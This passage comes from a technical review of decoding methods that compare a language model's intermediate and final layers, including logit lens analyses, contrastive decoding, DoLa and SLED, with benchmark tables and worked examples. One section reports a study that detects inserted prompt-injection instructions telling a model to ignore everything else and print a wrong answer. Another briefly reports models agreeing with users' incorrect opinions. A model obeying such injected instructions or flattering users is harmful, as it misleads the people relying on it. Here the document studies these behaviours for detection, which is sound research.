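| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Wrong | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Wrong | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

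In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helps as much as removing the late layers, while removing the late MLPs has almost no effect. That makes sense, because only attention can carry a label from an earlier example to the new case. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. GPT-J gains 10 points, GPT2-XL under 3, and GPT-NeoX less than the standard error. Even in GPT-J, stopping early recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

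Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy false labels, which they call false induction heads. They scored each head by where it attends when the model reaches the new case:

$$\mathrm{PM} = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{n-1}.$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the head's total attention to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case, $A_{\text{other}}$ is its attention to the remaining labels, and $n$ is the number of different labels. In a toy task that mislabels vegetables as sports, when the model reaches "beet", a high-scoring head attends to the "sport" labels that follow "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

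They picked GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads (about 1% of the total) using only the toy task, and set their outputs to zero. Averaged over the fourteen real datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong labels and prompts with correct ones, with little loss of accuracy on the correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while for random sets of heads this difference averaged about zero. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the five heads closed only about 15% of the gap, and on two of the datasets the gap grew.

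The final layer may not be making a mistake. Someone who labels every sports story "business" may be using a private code, and the most likely next label in that document is "business". Halawi and colleagues partly address this possibility. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the early exits did no better than chance, so the middle layers' good answers had depended on the ordinary meanings of the original labels. That result doesn't settle which answer the user wants. The final layer is less accurate when labels are scored by their ordinary meanings, but its answer may well be the better prediction of how the text will continue.

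Surprisingly, some overthinking also occurred when the examples had correct labels. Exiting at the critical layer improved accuracy on most of the datasets.

Newer models show the same effect. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with misleading and ordinary labels. Accuracy reached about 100% at layers 9 to 11 in both conditions, but by layer 14 it had fallen to 0% with misleading labels and 49% with ordinary ones. Only about half of the fall to 0% can therefore be attributed to the misleading labels. Copying hidden states from the ordinary runs into the misleading ones at just five layers recovered 89.2% of the difference, a result that doesn't rely on a lens.

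Flattery may work similarly in some models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gave models 200 pairs of prompts in which a user states either a correct or an incorrect opinion, and measured how differently the model treats the two at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B-IT and Mistral-7B, the difference peaked in the middle layers, at 127% and 89% above its final value, and the later layers then weakened it. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference grew all the way to the last layer. By this measure, a correction that goes back to a middle layer could recover a stronger distinction in the two smaller models but not in Llama-3.1-70B.

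### Losing count of letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of letter counting, seems at first to show the same thing without a misleading prompt. It tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on how often a letter occurs in a word, using 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave one fixed answer, usually "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

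Yet the models had information about the count. Linear probes trained on the hidden state at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. This held for words the probes had not seen in training, and whether or not the model answered correctly. Accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. So some information is lost between the two positions, before the last layers.

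The logit lens pointed to a second loss near the output. On prompts that the models got wrong, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The last layer's attention and MLP both contributed to this increase in Qwen, while the last MLP accounted for almost all of it in LLaMA. Versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters and instruction-tuned versions behaved similarly.

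This is weaker evidence for overruled answers than Halawi and colleagues' results, for two reasons. First, the lens curves average about 100 prompts, all chosen because the final answer was wrong, so a wrong answer had to rank first at the final layer. Second, a model that promotes "1" in its last layer presumably also does so when the correct answer is 1, which helps in those cases.

The other reason is that a probe's success doesn't show that the middle layer *predicts* the right count. As Halawi and colleagues point out, a probe learns to find the answer in any direction of the hidden state, whereas the logit lens uses only directions that the model decodes. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where a model had output a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. A probe can therefore find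 the right answer when the output is wrong, even if the layers don't disagree.

### When the last layers do the correcting

Sometimes the final layers are right. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a 28-layer model instructed not to use a certain word, and tracked that word's probability with the logit lens. The probability was near zero up to layer 21. When the model followed the instruction, the probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell. When it didn't, the probability kept rising. Using layer 25's prediction instead of the final layer's would therefore have made the forbidden word more likely in the cases where the model followed the instruction.

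Both this and the mislabelled examples involve a late reversal in which context overrides an otherwise likely word. They differ in whether the context should have overridden it, and the trajectory alone isn't enough to tell.

### Newer models commit later

Much of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 or earlier. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du et al., 2026) compares each layer with the last in eight models, the newest of them from 2025. It measures the similarity of hidden states, logits and the ten top-ranked tokens on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. In Llama2-7B, similarity to the final layer rises early and smoothly. In Llama3-8B and the Qwen models, it stays low through most of the network, then climbs steeply near the end. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is an exception because its logits resemble the final ones from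 early on, though the order of the top candidates keeps changing.

They also measured how much computation each model could skip by stopping once a layer's similarity to the last passed a threshold, assuming these similarities were known in advance. The table shows the share of layers skipped on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) when accuracy is allowed to drop by up to about five points.

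| Model | Skipped on MMLU | Skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

In most of the newer models, almost no earlier layer can replace the last one. Training seems to be part of the reason. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers grew less like the final one as pretraining went on, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B aligned with its final layer deeper in the network than the base version did. Larger models in the same family, however, usually show more similarity across layers.

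If a middle layer differs from the final one on nearly every token, its disagreement on any particular token is a less informative signal. But Wei and colleagues used the logit lens rather than a tuned lens, so some of the difference may come from errors in translating the middle layer's state into token predictions. Their study also measures how closely a layer's predictions match the final layer's, not whether they are correct.

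Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, checked the answers. They gave models short family stories that stop mid-sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word should be "daughter". The difficulty depends on how many relationships the model has to chain together, from two to ten. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

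In every model, the logit lens put most of its probability on family words from about two-thirds of the way up. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to easy stories began to appear a few layers before correct answers to hard ones. Most smaller models did not show this difference. Depth therefore seems to help somewhat with harder questions, which is a reason to be careful about using layers that are too early.

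In almost all the models, the last layers then spread the probability out again, taking some from family words. Curth and colleagues suggest that these layers may be adjusting the model's confidence. If so, a fall in the right answer's probability near the end can reflect good calibration, without changing which answer ranks first.

Phi-4-Reasoning had the largest drop. On ten-step stories, it was up to 50% accurate at intermediate layers but only 10% accurate at the final layer, where its top-ranked token was often the kind of blank used in fill-in-the-gap exercises. Curth and colleagues think this was partly because the prompt didn't use the chat format the model was trained on. An earlier layer would have given better answers here, but a properly formatted prompt might have done so too.

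### Does disagreement predict errors?

Correcting only some tokens requires a way to identify them. Belrose and colleagues tested whether prediction trajectories could be used to detect unusual inputs. They ran Pythia-12B on nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an inserted instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer, then trained standard outlier detectors on the normal prompts only.

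The table gives the AUROC of one of the two detectors, the local outlier factor. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline measures how far a single middle-layer hidden state lies from the usual ones, without comparing layers.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Single-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
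| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens detected the attack perfectly on five tasks, mostly ones where the attack had severely reduced the model's accuracy (on BoolQ, accuracy fell from 67.1% to zero). It beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge. Trajectories clearly contain a signal of the attack, but in most of these tests a single hidden state contained it too.

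They also looked at prediction depth, the number of layers it takes for the top-ranked answer to stop changing. On all eleven tasks they reported, examples whose answers settled late tended to be ones the model had learned late in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. Late settling is therefore a rough sign of difficulty. The final layer is more likely to be wrong on difficult questions, but the middle layer is likely to be wrong on them too.

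Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained a classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using six open models and questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. Its inputs came from the logit lens at every layer, and included the uncertainty of each layer's prediction and the rank of the token that the model finally chose. AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. On TriviaQA, the classifier was right about 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 57% to 74% for always guessing the more common outcome. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

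The final layer's uncertainty and its probability for the chosen token were the most useful features in the TriviaQA classifiers. But in all six models, classifiers that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than those that used only the final layer. This may be partly because they had dozens of layers to draw on instead of one. The classifiers were also trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so their results show that the signal exists, but not that a method without labels can find it. By contrast, *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that uncertainty separates hallucinated answers from sound ones most clearly in the final layer, with a similar trend starting several layers earlier.

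Some errors involve no late disagreement. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips that a model identified correctly from the audio. When the model worked from a written caption instead and hallucinated, the wrong answer typically appeared at about the depth where correct answers normally emerge, and later layers never revised it. A method that relies on late changes would miss these errors, and going back to a slightly earlier layer would return the same wrong answer.

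### How the final layer can win on average and still lose on some prompts

Training minimises the average loss over a huge amount of text. An attention head that copies labels from earlier in the prompt lowers that average, because most labelled lists are labelled correctly. It does harm when the labels are wrong, but such prompts are too rare for training to remove it. Label copying can therefore explain both why the final layer does better than the middle layers on average and why it fails on mislabelled examples.

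Some invented numbers show how the averages work out.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Middle layer correct | Final layer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| Overruled | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 51% | 58% |

The final layer is 7 points more accurate than the middle layer overall, but 50 points less accurate on the overruled tokens. Always using the middle layer would lower accuracy to 51%. Using it only for the overruled tokens would raise accuracy to 60.5%, if those tokens could be identified.

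A detector doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. Suppose that it flags some tokens, that a fraction $q$ of them are overruled ones, and that within each group it flags tokens at random. Switching to the middle layer gains 50 points on the overruled tokens and loses 10 on the ordinary ones, so it pays when

$$0.50\,q > 0.10\,(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Only one in twenty tokens is overruled, so overruled tokens would have to be more than three times as common among those the detector flags. A detector that flags difficult tokens in general could easily fall short, because on most of them the final layer's guess may still be better than the middle layer's, even though both are poor.

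## Subtracting a middle layer's prediction from the final one

If a middle layer's prediction is a rougher version of the final one, subtracting it should leave what the later layers added. Researchers first subtracted a small model's predictions from a large model's, then applied the same method to two layers of one model.

### Contrasting a large model with a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to improve long passages of generated text. A model that always picks its most likely token tends to repeat itself, and one that samples tokens at random tends to drift off topic. Small models have such faults more often than large ones. So they ran a large model (the expert) alongside a small one (the amateur) and scored each possible next token by

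$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(w) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(w).$$

In one example, the expert assigned high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which were already in the text, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The amateur assigned "1961" a much lower probability, so after the subtraction it ranked above the other two.

On its own, the subtraction can also give high scores to absurd tokens. In the same example, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the amateur gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. Both numbers are negligible, but the first is 37,500 times the second, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. Obvious tokens, meanwhile, can score too low. "Unicorn" is two tokens, and after "unic" both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was almost zero, lower than the scores of bad continuations.

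The plausibility constraint deals with both problems. It keeps only the tokens that satisfy

$$p_{\text{expert}}(w) \ge \alpha \max_v p_{\text{expert}}(v),$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability. "NetMessage" fails this test. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so it wins whatever its score. The method depends heavily on the constraint. When Li and colleagues removed it for GPT-2 XL, a measure of similarity to human writing called MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

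With the constraint in place, human judges preferred the contrastive text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most likely tokens. Within the GPT-2 family, the widest size gap between expert and amateur worked best, but a weaker amateur isn't always better. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, lowered MAUVE to 0.73 because its mistakes are unlike the expert's. In summarisation, using a small summariser as the amateur gave worse results than using none, because the small model gave high probability to good summaries. The amateur must make the expert's mistakes more often than the expert does, without sharing too many of the expert's correct answers.

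*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) extended the method to mathematics problems, where it helped consistently only when the model wrote out its reasoning.

### Taking the weaker prediction from the same model

Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, replaced the small model with a middle layer. They called the method autocontrastive decoding and tested it mainly on GPT2-Medium, subtracting layer 12's prediction from layer 24's. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the model and trained new output heads on about 650 million tokens of web text. Unlike a tuned lens, these heads were trained to predict the actual next token. They also trained a new head for the final layer, so that differences in training would not show up as disagreement between layers.

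Autocontrastive decoding also treats excluded tokens differently. Li and colleagues ruled them out by giving them a score of minus infinity. Autocontrastive decoding keeps their final-layer probabilities and divides the remaining probability among the plausible tokens, in proportion to the softmax of their contrast scores. This gives a complete distribution over the vocabulary, which works with any method of choosing tokens.

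The contrast made the output much less repetitive. With GPT2-Medium always choosing its top token, it raised a diversity score on Wikipedia passages from 0.21 to 0.75, where 1 means no repeated phrases. Three language researchers compared texts written from 40 prompts and overall rated GPT2-Medium with the contrast slightly above GPT2-XL, a model four times its size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from its wider context, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.51 for GPT2-XL.

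However, perplexity on general Wikipedia text almost doubled, from 30.0 to 57.2. Contrasting the layers often improved the choice of a single token, but it made the probabilities a much worse estimate of what comes next.

Gera and colleagues suggest that if each layer improves the prediction in a consistent direction, extending that direction might approximate a model with more layers. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, worked out the equivalent idea for two models. They considered a weaker subtraction, in which $z$ stands for a model's logits and $T$ is greater than 1:

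$$z_{\text{expert}}(w) - \tfrac{1}{T}\, z_{\text{amateur}}(w).$$

Suppose that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Then this formula gives the logits of a hypothetical larger model, scaled down by a constant factor. With sizes $s_{\text{expert}}$ and $s_{\text{amateur}}$, the hypothetical model's size is

$$\left(\frac{s_{\text{expert}}^{\,T}}{s_{\text{amateur}}}\right)^{1/(T-1)}.$$

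For Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters and $T = 2$, this comes to 680 billion parameters. As $T$ approaches 1, the size grows without limit. Autocontrastive decoding and DoLa both use $T = 1$, so the score depends only on how much each token's probability changed. The final layer's own ranking only determines which tokens pass the constraint.

### DoLa step by step

Chuang and colleagues used the same subtraction in DoLa, a method for making models more accurate about facts. DoLa trains no new heads, and it chooses the reference layer separately for each token. It works as follows, where $p$ is the final layer's distribution and $q_j$ is the distribution at layer $j$.

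1. Apply the model's output head to every second layer within a chosen range. For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the range is either layers 0 to 15 or layers 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the embedding.
2. Choose as the reference layer $M$ the one whose distribution has the largest JSD from the final layer's.
3. Apply the plausibility constraint to the final layer's distribution, with $\alpha = 0.1$.
4. Give each remaining token the score $\log \frac{p(w)}{q_M(w)}$, and every other token minus infinity.
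5. Apply softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.
6. Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, using a repetition penalty of 1.2. Without it, DoLa tends to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

The method needs no labels while the model generates text, but Chuang and colleagues used labelled validation questions to choose the range of layers in step 1. The upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA, a test with short answers that depend on a key fact, while the lower layers were better for longer texts and reasoning.

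The reasoning behind step 2 is that a large disagreement means the model changed its prediction a lot after that layer, perhaps by adding facts. In a test of this idea with LLaMA-7B on news sentences with the names marked, the layer with the largest JSD was in the upper half of the model for 59% of tokens in names, but only 22% of other tokens. For 76% of those other tokens, it was layer 0.

When DoLa can choose only from the lower layers, it subtracts the embedding layer's prediction for at least three-quarters of ordinary tokens. That prediction uses only the current token, so subtracting it is a much more modest correction than subtracting a partly computed answer.

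Hugging Face's implementation feeds the middle hidden state to the unembedding matrix without the final normalisation, so its readout is not quite the logit lens. If the hidden state is a short vector, the logits are close together and the distribution is almost flat, so subtracting it hardly changes the ranking. The code also computes the two KL divergences from the midpoint to each layer, the reverse of the standard JSD. This makes little difference in the British Columbia example (0.052 nats instead of 0.048), but the reversed measure has no upper limit, so it could sometimes select a different layer.

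### The same subtraction can help or harm

For the prompt "The capital of British Columbia is", the final layer's top probability is 0.50, so the constraint excludes tokens below 0.05. Vancouver, Victoria and Surrey all pass. Softmax undoes the logarithm in the score, so the new probabilities are the ratios $p/q$ divided by their sum.

| Token | Middle layer | Final layer | Ratio | After contrast |
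|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Victoria | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.67 | 0.68 |
| Surrey | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The subtraction ranks Victoria first, although neither layer did. DoLa is designed on the assumption that the later layers move the prediction in the right direction but not far enough, as they do here.

Now suppose the middle layer predicted the right answer and the later layers changed the prediction to a wrong one. The final layer's distribution is the same as before.

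| Token | Middle layer | Final layer | Ratio | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.61 |
| Victoria | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Surrey | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The contrast raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers the right one's from 0.40 to 0.14. Even Surrey, whose probability was the same in both layers, moves ahead of Victoria. The formula treats the two cases alike because it gives the highest score to whichever plausible token's probability grew by the largest factor.

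The contrast can produce a wrong answer even when the final layer still ranks the right one first. With the same middle layer, suppose the final layer gives Vancouver 0.40, Victoria 0.50 and Surrey 0.10. Both layers rank Victoria first, but Vancouver's probability has doubled between them while Victoria's has fallen. The contrast therefore gives Vancouver about 0.54, Victoria 0.19 and Surrey 0.27, and the model answers Vancouver. Curth and colleagues found that the last layers of most models spread probability out again after the answer has emerged, so this loss of confidence may be common.

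Chang and colleagues describe a similar failure between two models, which they call "obvious blindness". In their example, both models favored "Bees", the best answer to a simple question, but only the larger one also gave some probability to "Invertebrates", so the contrast ranked "Invertebrates" first. They argue that the constraint reduces this problem without solving it. A stricter threshold would exclude more of these rare answers but also make the text less varied.

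To see what the constraint does prevent, change the prompt to "The largest city in British Columbia is", for which Vancouver is correct.

| Token | Middle layer | Final layer | Contrast without constraint | Contrast with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Victoria | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Surrey | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the constraint, a rise of three percentage points is enough to make Victoria the answer. With it, the threshold is 0.09, and only Vancouver passes. (Autocontrastive decoding would also choose Vancouver, but would leave all three final probabilities as they were.)

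The constraint preserves confident mistakes in the same way. Once the top token's probability exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so DoLa has to choose the top token. A model that assigns 95% probability to Vancouver as the capital will still output Vancouver. Other versions of the subtraction may not help much with such errors either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 settings of a layer contrast on 200 confident errors and found no meaningful net gain.

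The constraint can also improve a model's output by itself. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that in models that answer questions about images, using only the constraint during sampling matched the gains of several contrastive methods. This matters less when a model always chooses its top token, as in most of DoLa's generation tests, because the final layer's top token always passes the constraint.

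### DoLa's results on four LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa in 2023 on the original LLaMA models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model scores a true answer highest, and its MC2 score is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers. In FACTOR, the model chooses the one true completion of a passage from four options. StrategyQA questions take several steps of reasoning. Each cell gives the score without DoLa and then with it.

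| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR News | FACTOR Wiki | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

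The MC2 scores rose by 13 to 23 points. Most of the others rose by one to four points, though four rose by less than one and the 7B model's MC1 score rose by 6.6. Two scores fell, the 7B model's GSM8K score by 0.3 points and the 33B model's MC1 score by 1.2.

About half of the 7B model's MC2 gain came from leaving out the softmax in step 5. Chuang and colleagues did this only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, because the scores were better without it. With the softmax, the model's MC2 score was 52.2 instead of 63.8. *Steering off Course* (2025) also found a much smaller, though still substantial, gain with the softmax, and mostly insignificant gains in other models.

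Little of the MC2 gain seems to depend on the middle layers. When Chuang and colleagues always subtracted the embedding layer's prediction, the 7B model still scored 61.7. Part of the gain may instead come from the constraint. In the multiple-choice tests, every token that failed it received a score of −1,000, which is far larger in magnitude than any ordinary log ratio. An answer with fewer such tokens would therefore usually score higher, whatever the reference layer predicted.

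TruthfulQA also has an open-ended version, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether the models' own answers were true and informative. DoLa raised the share that were both by 12 to 17 percentage points at every model size. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the 33B model answered July 4, 1776 without DoLa and gave the correct date, August 2, with it.

The 33B model's truthfulness score nevertheless fell with DoLa, from 62.5% to 56.4%, mostly because the model gave fewer refusals. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the share of such replies dropped from 38.1% to 8.2%. Among the remaining answers, about 39% were true without DoLa and about 53% with it. DoLa therefore seems to have improved the answers on average, but also replaced some harmless refusals with false statements. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined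 to comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide.

### Does the choice of layer matter?

As a control, Chuang and colleagues repeated the FACTOR test with a randomly chosen reference layer instead of the one with the largest JSD. The table gives accuracy on the Wiki questions.

| Model | Without contrast | Random layer | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
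| 13B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| 33B | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| 65B | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

In the three larger models, subtracting a random layer made results worse overall, so the constraint alone cannot explain DoLa's gains there. In the 7B model, even subtracting a random layer helped a little. The pattern was the same on the News questions.

The same reference layer can be used for every token. On most of the TruthfulQA and FACTOR tests, a single fixed layer, picked with validation questions, did slightly better than DoLa's token-by-token choice. DoLa did better at all four model sizes on StrategyQA and at three of the four on GSM8K. A fixed layer is also harder to choose reliably. For the 7B model, the best layer was 10 on one sample of GSM8K questions and 2 on another.

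Subtracting a smaller model's prediction did worse than subtracting a layer's on the reasoning tests. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B's prediction, GSM8K accuracy fell from 16.7% to 9.1% in the 13B model and from 51.2% to 44.0% in the 65B model. They suggest that LLaMA-7B can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its prediction removes some of the larger model's good reasoning. The large model's lower layers lack that ability, which makes them safer to subtract. Li and colleagues had found the same problem with summarisation.

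DoLa also adds little to generation time, because a single run of the model produces the hidden states of every layer. The increase in time per token ranged from 1% in the 65B model to 8% in the 13B model.

### Opposite effects on hallucination

Gera and colleagues note that autocontrastive decoding can increase hallucination. Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa, which uses almost the same subtraction, reduces it, and they attribute the difference to model size. They suggest that small models don't learn enough facts for their layers to differ in ways that are useful to amplify.

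To test this, they applied DoLa to GPT2-Medium. Accuracy on FACTOR fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on the News questions and from 31.6% to 20.9% on the Wiki questions. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. These near-chance scores fit their explanation that if two layers make nearly the same prediction, subtracting one from the other removes most of the information and leaves mainly noise.

The readout could also have contributed. Like Mamba, GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its embeddings and its output, so its earliest layers may just return the input token. For this reason, Chuang and colleagues excluded the embedding layer when they applied DoLa to another model, MPT-7B. With that layer excluded, DoLa raised MPT-7B's scores on most tests but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 8.3% to 8.0%.

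The two papers also measured different things. Gera and colleagues describe their observation as anecdotal and give no figures for it. Their method was meant to stop repetition, and a model that repeats itself makes few new claims that could be false. In one of their examples, GPT2-Medium continued a sentence about the first ironclads (nineteenth-century warships) with all-steel armour. It soon began repeating the prompt without the contrast, but with the contrast it dated one ship to 1230 and another to 1252, and added that both "wore steel shields". The text was more varied and contained more false statements, which could happen even if the contrast made no individual claim less accurate.

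Size may still be the main cause, but the evidence is weak. The smallest LLaMA model has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT2-Medium, and Chuang and colleagues tested no models of intermediate size. The two models also differ in training data and in how they handle embeddings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

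## Estimating a better target from how the prediction changes across layers

DoLa compares the final layer with one earlier layer and scores plausible tokens only by how much their probability rose between the two. SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) compares the final layer with every earlier layer. It uses the differences to estimate a better distribution, then moves the final logits part of the way toward it. Zhang and colleagues base the method on an argument about how models learn.

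### The reasoning behind SLED

Suppose that someone knew the true distribution $r$ of the next token. The error of any set of logits $z$ would then be

$$E(z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z)).$$

Training a model reduces this error on its training text. The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and here it has a simple form:

$$\nabla E(z) = \mathrm{softmax}(z) - r.$$

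In the British Columbia example, the final layer gives Vancouver, Victoria and Surrey probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, while the true distribution gives Victoria 1. The gradient is therefore (0.50, −0.60, 0.10). A small step in the opposite direction (gradient descent) raises Victoria's logit and lowers the other two.

During generation nobody supplies $r$, so SLED has to estimate it. Let $z_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ be the logits and the distribution at layer $\ell$, and $z_L$ and $p$ those at the final layer. The final logits are usually closer to the truth than an earlier layer's. Zhang and colleagues go further and assume that the change from $z_\ell$ to $z_L$ roughly follows gradient descent. With the signs reversed, this means that

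$$z_\ell - z_L \quad\text{points in roughly the same direction as}\quad q_\ell - r.$$

Only $r$ is unknown, so a natural estimate is the $r$ that makes the two directions match best. Searching all possible distributions would take too long, so SLED tries only those that put all the probability on a single token.

### The algorithm

SLED repeats these steps for every token it generates. Here $e_i$ is the distribution that gives token $i$ a probability of 1.

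1. Take the $k$ tokens with the highest final logits as candidates.
2. For each earlier layer and each candidate, compute the cosine similarity between the observed change and the gradient that the candidate would produce if it were correct. Replace negative values with zero:

$$c_{\ell,i} = \max\big(\cos(z_\ell - z_L,\; q_\ell - e_i),\, 0\big).$$

3. Square the similarities, add them up over the layers, and divide by the total to get a target distribution $t$:

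$$t_i = \frac{\sum_\ell c_{\ell,i}^2}{\sum_\ell \sum_j c_{\ell,j}^2}.$$

4. Move the final logits one gradient step toward the target:

$$\tilde z_i = z_{L,i} - \eta\,(p_i - t_i).$$

5. Give every token outside the top $k$ a very low logit, such as −1,000.

Squaring widens the gaps between candidates without reducing the target to a single token. It also gives more weight to layers whose change closely matches some candidate's gradient. (The full formulas include a softmax temperature, which is 1 here.)

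Zhang and colleagues call $\eta$ the evolution rate and $k$ the evolution scale. The rate sets how far the output moves from the final layer's prediction toward the target, and the scale sets how many tokens are included. In their code's instructions, they recommend rates from 0.5 to 3 and scales of 5, 10 or 20, although their sample command for TruthfulQA uses a scale of 75. SLED needs no labels while it runs, but Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using about 5% of the benchmark questions.

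In the British Columbia example, suppose the logits are the log-probabilities, there is a single earlier layer, and the rate is 1. The observed change $z_\ell - z_L$ is (0.18, −0.98, 0.92). If Victoria is correct, the gradient at the middle layer is (0.60, −0.85, 0.25), which points in a similar direction. The dot product is 1.17 and the lengths are 1.35 and 1.07, so the cosine similarity is about 0.81.

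| Token | Rise in log-probability | Similarity after clipping | Target | Final layer | After SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Victoria | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Surrey | −0.92 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The target assigns almost all its probability to Victoria. Victoria's logit rises from −0.92 to −0.32, which puts it first. DoLa's output for the same two layers is similar, with probabilities of 0.21, 0.68 and 0.10.

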